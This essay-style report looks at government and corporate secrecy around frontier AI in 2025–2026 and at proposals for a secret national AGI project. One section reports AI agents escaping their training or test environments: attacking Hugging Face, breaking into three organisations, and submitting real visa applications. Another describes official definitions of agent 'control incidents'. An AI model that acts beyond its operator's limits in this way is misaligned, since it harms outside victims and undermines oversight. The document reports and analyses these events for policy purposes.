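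Inspections in Iraq had worked better. Before the 1991 war, Western intelligence had missed Iraq's main production plant, Al Hakam, and coalition aircraft never bombed it. After the war, UN inspectors spent four years comparing Iraqi statements with documents and purchases, including 40 tons of bacterial nutrients that a British company had sold to the Health Ministry. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had much wider powers than the trilateral teams, because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed sanctions. No government would give a rival such powers voluntarily, so the inspectors' success in Iraq doesn't show that ordinary inspections would have exposed the Soviet programme.

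Russia has never opened its core military laboratories to outsiders, and a 2025 American assessment said it was extensively modernising old weapons sites. Members of the convention resumed discussions of verification in December 2023. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) suggests that the study of microbial traces and openly available data may now offer possibilities that negotiators lacked in the 1990s. The United States has also proposed an AI system to monitor compliance, though Smithson thinks inspectors would still have to provide the proof. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and expect that strengthening it would require declarations, visits and inspections like those chemical plants already accept.

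## Government AI work behind closed doors in 2025 and 2026

Most people who know how to build frontier AI work for companies, whereas in most of the earlier programmes governments set up the secret organisations and decided who could join. AI companies kept their own secrets before officials took much interest, and the US government now adds a second layer of secrecy, for example when it runs a commercial model on a classified network. Some policy researchers want the state to go further and build the most advanced AI itself.

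### What companies already hide

A company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them has the model. Companies also hide their training methods and data, mainly from competitors. They rely on contracts and trade-secret law, which restrain people less than classification does, because an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks a lawsuit, while one who leaks classified information may go to prison. Researchers often change employers and take their tacit knowledge with them, so ideas probably spread faster between companies than between the compartments of a state programme.

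The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was about 40 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and companies, so the fall isn't an exact measure of changed behaviour. IBM scored 95, but its models are well behind the frontier, so its disclosures reveal little about the most capable systems. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

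Companies can also use a model for months before the public hears of it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During such a gap, outsiders can only guess what the best existing model can do, and officials may not know much more.

President Trump tried to narrow the gap for officials with an order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for compulsory licensing. It covers models whose hacking and cyber defence abilities pass a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmarking process.

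The government has a reason to keep the tests secret, because publishing them would show attackers which abilities worry it most. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly to all companies. Cryptographers made a similar complaint about the hidden design rules of DES. They could at least study the finished cipher, just as researchers can run their own tests on an AI model once it is on sale.

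### The Genesis Mission

The American government's most prominent AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is fairly open. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the Department of Energy will connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. It will use this to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

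The order requires the platform to follow classification rules, and outside partners must pass strict vetting and obey export controls. Some such rules were unavoidable because the department's laboratories also design nuclear weapons. The rules allow secret work on the platform but do not make the whole programme secret. The order also directs officials to look for chances to collaborate with other countries. The Secretary of Energy must report to the President each year on progress, including scientific publications, but the order does not say that the report will be public.

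On 22 July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Project topics include reactor design, battery recycling and the evolution of the universe. Some scientists worry that the nine-month first phase is too short for basic research.

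The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project much more in its ambition than in its methods. Groves hid his project from almost all of Congress, whereas anyone, including people in Beijing, can read the list of Genesis projects. The Huxiu article repeats the comparison in its headline but describes a science programme, drawing partly on the department's published list of awards. This openness should make the programme look less threatening.

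Some suspicion of the Genesis Mission will remain because part of its work is for national security. In June 2026, Trump told the Department of Energy to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions as well. Foreign governments can read that instruction, but they may never see the resulting projects.

### Commercial models on classified networks

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply a model that scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories would use on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By then Anthropic had adapted versions of its Claude models for agencies that handle classified information.

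The Pentagon does some of its AI work more openly. In December 2025 it introduced GenAI.mil, a hub where its staff can use commercial models. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office plans to add more models to the hub. The office changed its name after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the Pentagon has built a superhuman system.

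Public documents establish that governments use commercial AI models for secret work, but not that they develop new models in secret. Using a commercial model this way requires a secure computer and a copy of the weights, whereas developing a new one requires a large team of specialists and, at the frontier, some of the biggest data centres in the world.

| Activity | What the public record shows |
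|---|---|
| Running a commercial model on a classified network | Documented at Los Alamos and the Pentagon |
| Adapting a commercial model for secret work | Documented by companies and official policy |
| Training models for particular sciences | Planned openly in the Genesis order, with room for classified work |
| Building a new frontier model in secret | Official policy permits agencies to develop AI internally, but no public record shows a secret frontier project |

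The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI first. They may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also calls for highly secure computing centres and a classified annex within 90 days. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret project by reading the public part, because the annex could contain almost anything.

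A secret government project to match the leading companies seems unlikely so far. It would have to hire many well-known researchers, and their colleagues would notice them leaving, much as Flerov noticed that physicists had stopped publishing. It would also need enough chips and electricity for suppliers to notice. A smaller project, perhaps one that started from a company's model weights, would be far easier to hide.

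The memorandum also orders agencies to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, which suggests that the government is behind. The NSA was once years ahead of university researchers in codebreaking, but civil servants with clearances may have had worse AI models at work than at home.

To catch up, agencies must hire more technical staff and set up a reserve of outside experts. They must also offer companies help with security, which may include vetting company employees. This could reduce theft, but if vetting becomes a condition of working on the best models, companies may lose researchers who fail or refuse it. Strict vetting would likewise have kept Fermi and Szilard out of the Manhattan Project.

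Secret use may also make the models harder to improve. A company usually learns about errors from its customers, but an analyst with a Top Secret clearance cannot simply send the company a transcript. Cleared company staff can solve part of this problem, but this creates another compartment of restricted information. No public evidence shows how well the arrangement works.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

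In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over how the military could use Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February the government announced on social media that it was cutting off Anthropic, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The label barred military suppliers from using Anthropic's products in defence work, and the company feared that other customers would leave too. It sued in California on 9 March. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that trade associations and AI workers sent the court their own arguments. On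 26 March the judge temporarily blocked the measures. Semafor quoted the court as calling the move "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious".

The dispute continued because the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws. In April an appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to suspend the label under the second law, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In late August the judge in California ruled for Anthropic again. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, replied in early September that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

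The Pentagon's position has some merit because elected leaders and the courts should decide what the military may do, and a supplier that can withdraw its product in a war is a real danger. NSPM-11 addresses this risk by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not kept up with AI.

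Secrecy makes the wording of such a contract more important. A company can watch for misuse on its ordinary service and close an account, but it may see very little on a classified network, so it has to rely on what the customer promised. A promise to obey the law is also hard for outsiders to assess when officials interpret the law in secret. In 2013, leaked documents revealed that a secret American court had approved collecting records of nearly all domestic phone calls, based on a reading of the law that surprised some members of Congress who had voted for it.

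The public heard about the dispute because Anthropic was a private company that could refuse, publish its reasons and go to court. Szilard and his colleagues could not do the same in 1945, and their petition never reached Truman. But the Pentagon's reaction may make other companies less willing to refuse, because they can see what they might lose. If a company quietly accepts broad terms, the public may never learn what the company agreed to.

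### An unpublished order about a public model

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order ruled out compulsory licensing, the government restricted two models that Anthropic had already released. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign from American users quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone.

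Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood from conversations that officials had heard of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It argued that the demonstration it had reviewed showed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so the public had to rely on the account of a company with a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

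Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains the directive's probable legal basis. Under a 2018 export law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never applied one so broadly. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

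A private letter can be useful when an explanation would show attackers how to exploit a flaw. But the government's failure to publish a reason in this case encouraged suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. That suspicion may be wrong, since DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Without a published reason, though, other companies could not tell how to avoid a similar letter.

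The order also affected allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but by Anthropic's account the order made no exception for British users. Britain had faced a similar restriction under the McMahon Act of 1946. This one lasted less than three weeks. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Foreign governments and companies still learned that they could lose an American model in one evening, which gives them a reason to build or buy one elsewhere.

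### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael. They report to the President and his chief of staff. A few days earlier, executives of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on safeguards and outside auditors.

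The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

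Michael's job is to design a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and other incidents. Before the first meeting, the leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael is an awkward choice because he is a Pentagon official who had insisted that Anthropic was still a security risk, and Anthropic would be sending him its most embarrassing reports.

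On 16 October the NSA and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the definition excludes them. The agencies also define a near miss, which could help companies learn before anybody suffers harm. A shared definition should make reports easier to compare, but it does not require anyone to submit them.

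On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage companies to report cyberattacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites an official statement that members considered ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the protection was meant to encourage AI companies to report, and that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer. Bloomberg's source was an official who asked not to be named because the meeting was closed to the public. The task force may have discussed both groups, but outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which companies it meant to protect.

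Protecting companies from lawsuits could lead them to report more incidents, since they have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. It could also leave victims without a remedy and weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. A confidential system would help officials more than independent researchers, who need the details to look for mistakes that the company and the government both missed. The government could keep much of the benefit by publishing the reports with dangerous details removed.

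By mid-November the administration had announced no compulsory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. On 30 November Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report. The Justice Department announced a similarly named task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases about AI. None of the six tasks listed in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* is to collect incident reports.

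### What outsiders can establish about China

China also relies on companies and universities for most of its leading AI research, but they have much less freedom to refuse the state. Under military-civil fusion, a national strategy since 2015, the government encourages civilian organisations to share technology with the armed forces. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. A Chinese company could hardly sue the military in public over terms of use, so a dispute like Anthropic's would probably stay hidden.

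These rules show what the Chinese state can demand, but not what a particular company has done. In June 2025 an American official said that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was helping China's military and intelligence services. The public could not see most of the evidence, so people could judge the claim only by how much they trusted the official.

Published documents give firmer evidence of some military links. The Chinese military advertises many of its contracts, and researchers at Georgetown University collected nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were fairly new private companies rather than the traditional state-owned arms manufacturers. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, described a military chatbot built from an early version of Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published. Such papers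 and notices show that the military is interested in AI and buys it, but they contain little about the most sensitive projects, which the military would not advertise.

In early 2025 newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went anyway had to report their plans and describe their meetings when they returned. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. These accounts do not show how many researchers the limits affected. China had reason to worry that its researchers would be recruited or disclose sensitive information, but those who cannot travel miss informal conversations in which researchers from different laboratories share much of their tacit knowledge. Their foreign colleagues also lose one of the few ways to find out what Chinese scientists think about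 the risks of AI.

Yet Chinese companies are more open than their American rivals with model weights. They have published the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download and test. DeepSeek also published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in September 2025 describing how it trained its R1 model. Foreign researchers can therefore test the capabilities of a released Chinese model more thoroughly than those of a closed American one. But they cannot tell whether the company has a better unreleased model, or what the military has added to its own copy.

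China requires companies to register many of the generative AI services they offer to the public, but its rules exempt models that an organisation uses only internally. A secret military model would therefore not have to appear in the public register.

No public evidence shows that China is building a frontier model in a secret state project. As with the United States, this is only weak evidence that no such project exists, because both governments would try to hide one. NSPM-11 orders American intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, which is sensible if the findings can lower estimates of foreign capability as well as raise them. The Genesis order already states that America is in a race to dominate AI. Officials who start from that belief may read Chinese secrecy as proof of it, much as some analysts read Soviet secrecy during the missile gap.

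### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly left the environments in which companies were training or testing them and interfered with other people's computers. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

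Two other cases took longer to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In October it disclosed that a model had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but submitted the real one when the practice version failed to load, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

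| Incident | When it happened | First public disclosure | Who disclosed it | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Three to five days |
| Break-ins at three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Visa applications | May and August | October | Anthropic | Roughly two to five months |

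The longer delays do not prove that Anthropic hid anything, because the table measures each delay from the event, and a company may take months to notice that a test went wrong or to find out what the model did. Anthropic itself also told the government about the visa applications. But three cases cannot show how many others a company has found and kept quiet, or has never found.

Existing law did little to make the incidents public. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state law's threshold for reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned of the incidents from the companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers. OpenAI voluntarily allowed outside investigators to conduct an examination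 of the Hugging Face attack that was limited in scope, and they found that nearly 700 agents had taken part.

No comparable incident in a classified AI project is public, so any account of what outsiders would have learned about these incidents if the work had been classified is an inference. Hugging Face would probably still have noticed and announced the attack, since a victim outside the project is not bound by its secrecy, but it might never have learned whose agents were responsible. A government that traced the attack to its own secret project would have had strong reasons to say nothing, and employees who disagreed could have gone to prison for telling the press.

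The visa applications would probably have stayed secret, because the State Department would have had 20 unfinished forms that nobody processed and no reason to suspect an AI model. It is harder to judge whether the break-ins at the three organisations would have stayed secret, because the victims might have noticed them without Anthropic's help.

Classification might also have prevented some of the incidents. Agencies often keep their most secret systems on networks that are not connected to the internet, where an agent could not have reached Hugging Face or a visa website. But an agent on such a network could still do damage inside it, and there would be no outside victim to report it. Congressional committees might learn of it in closed session. Independent investigators would need clearances, and the agency responsible for the accident could decide whether they got them.

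## Proposals for a secret national AI project

A centralised AI project is a single effort, led or controlled by a government, to build the most advanced AI. Some people want the US government to run one in secret. Supporters usually want such a project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project predate today's models. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, found calls for a crash programme "thick on the ground" as early as 2019.

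### Three proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with its main arms manufacturers than to a government seizure of the companies, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site.

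That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and priority access to scarce supplies, but did not ask for secrecy. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters, "This is Manhattan Project 2", according to the Nuclear Museum. The Genesis Mission, which his department went on to run, is mostly open.

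The most detailed plan for a secret project is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published by the consultancy Gladstone AI. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, special forces operators and former intelligence agency hackers. It proposes a new data centre with security built in from the start, a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, and operations to disrupt rival projects abroad. It leaves open whether the government should nationalise AI companies or hire them.

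### The argument from theft

The best argument for a secret national AI project is that companies cannot protect their models from theft. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can quickly copy what took a company months and a fortune to train. If China can take the weights, American spending speeds up Chinese progress, and the United States has no real lead. Harris and Harris add that US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies do, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. The voluntary scheme of June 2026, which lets officials see some models before release, should have narrowed that gap.

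Researchers at RAND, a think tank that often works for the US government, have defined five levels of security for AI models. The highest would have to withstand a state organisation with a thousand or more staff and years to spend on the attack. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that such an organisation could attack the network, recruit employees and tamper with hardware at the same time, while specialists worked out details of the model from the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop such an organisation without government help.

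The public evidence of theft is thinner. Harris and Harris write that all the leading American companies are "almost certainly" penetrated by China. They cite a Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and a break-in at Microsoft. None of these was a theft of a frontier model's weights. The engineer took designs for chips and data-centre software, and OpenAI said its defences had blocked the emails. For the claim that states regularly steal weights, Harris and Harris rely on unnamed insiders, one of whom reported a joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The insiders may be right, but outsiders can't check. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but the public still can't tell whether he was correct, because thieves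 have no reason to disclose a successful theft.

Even if the threat is as bad as Harris and Harris believe, it is a more direct argument for better security than for a government project. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that most of a company's staff never need to read the full weights. Only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules, and a company could set them up with government help. Harris and Harris themselves recommend steps to take without a national project.

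Training methods are much harder to protect than weights, because researchers know them and can explain many of them in a short conversation. To keep them secret, a project would have to control whom its researchers talk to and where they work next. Aschenbrenner accepts this and wants close vetting, constant monitoring, strict compartmentalization, and less freedom to leave. The proposals therefore depend on controlling researchers, which is the most damaging kind of secrecy.

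Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A project that never released its model would be safe from distillation, but it would lose the customers who pay for the work and find the model's mistakes.

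### Who could get a clearance

A secret project would have to recruit from a field with many immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 38% of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. (The often-cited figure of nearly 50% from China covers top researchers worldwide.) Few of the Chinese researchers appear to have left since. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the country. When Meta announced a superintelligence team in mid-2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, seven of them born in China.

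Eligibility for a US security clearance depends first on citizenship, not on where someone studied. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to a particular programme, but only to information the United States would be willing to release to that person's own country, and only if investigators can check the last ten years of the person's life.

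| Researcher | Ordinary clearance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen with no close foreign ties | Possible | A wait of months or longer |
| Naturalised citizen with parents in China | Possible | Must satisfy officials that China could not use the parents to apply pressure |
| British citizen | No, but limited access is possible | Must have rare skills, and sees only what Washington would release to London |
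| Chinese citizen, even with permanent residence | No | Limited access is practically useless, since Washington releases almost no secrets to Beijing |

Nobody has published a count of how many researchers at the leading companies fall into each row. Harris and Harris would probably be stricter than the table, because they warn that China also uses American citizens with family or money on the mainland. The danger is real, since a person who would never sell a secret may give one up to protect a parent. But a project that excluded everyone with such ties would turn away many people whom the law allows it to clear. Other researchers would not apply. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

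The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen is the usual precedent for losing an expert through a security decision. He moved from China to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and held a security clearance during the war. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

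In June 1950 the US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and nobody has produced good proof. Unable to do much of his work, he decided to go back to China. Officials seized his papers, held him for two weeks and then kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, around the time China released a group of captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, who was Under Secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, called the country's treatment of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Within a few years of his return, Qian was leading China's missile programme, which fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

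China would have built missiles without Qian, though probably later. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and engineers in the late 1950s, and China had other scientists trained abroad. But Qian knew how to organise a large research programme and could teach people who had never seen one. Holding him for five years did not make that tacit knowledge obsolete. China's AI companies are already strong, so a single returning researcher would matter less to them than Qian did in 1955. If a new project excluded hundreds of researchers at once, the loss could be greater.

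Klaus Fuchs is the counterexample, a spy whom the Manhattan Project admitted for his scarce skills. No vetting policy avoids both mistakes, because a rule that kept out every possible Fuchs would also keep out many researchers like Qian. I think the loss of those researchers is easier to overlook because nobody investigates it. Nevo's approach would ease this trade-off by letting a project restrict the weights to a small cleared group while other staff work outside it. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA required two authorised people to approve sensitive actions, a check that works regardless of nationality.

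The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that talent and steady research funding were the real lessons of the Manhattan Project, and that China is now the country applying them. On that view, a national AI project that copied the wartime security restrictions but lost immigrant researchers would be following the wrong lesson.

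### Safety research without outsiders

AI companies now let some outsiders, including Britain's AI Security Institute, test their models before release. Academics study models that other companies have published and try to repeat the results. In a secret project, testers would need clearances, foreign institutes would need an agreement between governments, and most academics would have only older models to study. The most important safety results often concern the newest models, because some problems may appear only in more capable systems.

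Aschenbrenner reasonably replies that secrecy could give a project time to make its AI safe. A project with a secure lead of two years can stop for months to fix a dangerous fault, whereas one two months ahead probably won't. A single project would also end the commercial race between American companies. But its leaders would have to know they were ahead and choose to use the lead for safety. Nearly everyone at Los Alamos kept working after the news that Germany had no serious bomb programme.

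Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI, and asks how it could do so less dangerously. Drawing on interviews with specialists, she proposes seven remedies:

- rules for passing warnings from technical staff to the leadership, with protection for dissenters
- a right to halt the work that both technical staff and leaders can use, and checkpoints where the team must show that it is safe to continue
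- a board of technical experts, with power from Congress to forbid new training runs
- internal auditors, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe
- a group to follow rivals' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises, including theft of the weights
- a project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement
- limits on how far AI systems may speed up the research themselves

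Under the first and most fully developed remedy, technical teams would report every few months, and also whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities or its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set amount. In 2025, OpenAI's policy required new tests at each doubling, Anthropic's at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to justify a pause, so that the leaders have time to act.

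She suggests an emergency channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff with less urgent concerns would use a dissent channel, where a representative could argue for them so that they stayed anonymous. The project would have to resolve each dispute rather than just record it. She would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking out made a catastrophe less likely. American law now generally requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a system that has not yet done harm.

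These remedies would have helped at Oak Ridge, where somebody elsewhere in the programme knew the answer, but they would help less with a mistake that everyone inside shared. The board, the auditors and the risk team would all hold clearances from the same government, read the same secret reports and probably know one another. The board's power to forbid a training run is the most valuable of the seven remedies, though also the one a President in a hurry would be least likely to accept. It would give scientists who object somebody to appeal to who could say no, which the scientists who signed Szilard's petition did not have.

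### How a rival might respond

Supporters of a secret project usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this assumption is a reason to reject the proposal. If it is true and China believes it, an American project close to success threatens China with permanent subjection and gives it a strong reason to attack first. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control the system, and a government able to overpower every foreign state could also overpower its own citizens. They conclude that the United States and China should agree to restrain development, and that each would prefer this if it could trust the other.

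The first step is the most persuasive, but it depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which may differ from what American writers believe. If they think superintelligence is distant or overrated, they won't start a war over a data centre, but they also won't see much reason to sign an agreement. Aschenbrenner's supporters can also reply that China may race whatever America does. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires China to be alarmed enough to strike but calm enough to negotiate. This is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both in roughly that state for much of the Cold War.

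Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a similar view of a Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate through AI, starting with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, going on to strike its data centres. They argue that fear of sabotage should deter all states from trying, and call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

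Secrecy makes this kind of deterrence less reliable. A government can only threaten a project it knows about, and it has to judge how close the project is to success. If it underestimates the project's progress, its threat may come too late to matter, and if it overestimates that progress, it may bomb a harmless data centre. Analysts who could not see Soviet missile factories overestimated the number of missiles by a factor of ten or more. The security that protects the weights would also hide reassuring facts, such as a failed training run or a pause in the project. Harris and Harris also want the American project to sabotage foreign ones from the beginning, so a rival that discovered the project would have little reason to wait before acting against it.

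*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes how outsiders might notice a secret national AI project. A government might abruptly make its AI policy more nationalistic or spend large, unexplained sums on partnerships with companies. A laboratory might suddenly ask for a vastly larger budget, which would suggest it had found a way to use the money. Rumours would probably spread among researchers, who tend to know one another. None of these signs is proof, since a government may turn nationalistic for ordinary political reasons.

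Levin and Maas also explain why the signs of a secret project could be faint. It could work through companies that the government secretly supported, with computers in many locations, instead of gathering its scientists in one remote place as Los Alamos did. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of national income at their peak, and Levin and Maas used that share to estimate a cost of some $80 billion a year. In 2020 that was more than any company could spend, and it would have stood out. Technology companies now spend more than that on data centres every year, so a secret project's spending could be hidden among theirs.

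Governments' willingness to cooperate on AGI could change suddenly. As long as nobody knows how to build AGI, a government loses little by cooperating with others. Once it believes that only money is needed, it may assume that its rivals have reached the same conclusion and start building at once, even if the belief is wrong. A government that mistakenly thinks a rival has a secret project could therefore start one of its own.

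### One project or several

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, set out the case for and against merging Western efforts in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between China and the West, which matters more. It could make security easier, because the government would have only one organisation to guard and more reason to guard it. But it would also show foreign spies where to concentrate, and the government could help several companies with their security without merging them. Forethought finds neither the effect on racing nor the effect on security decisive.

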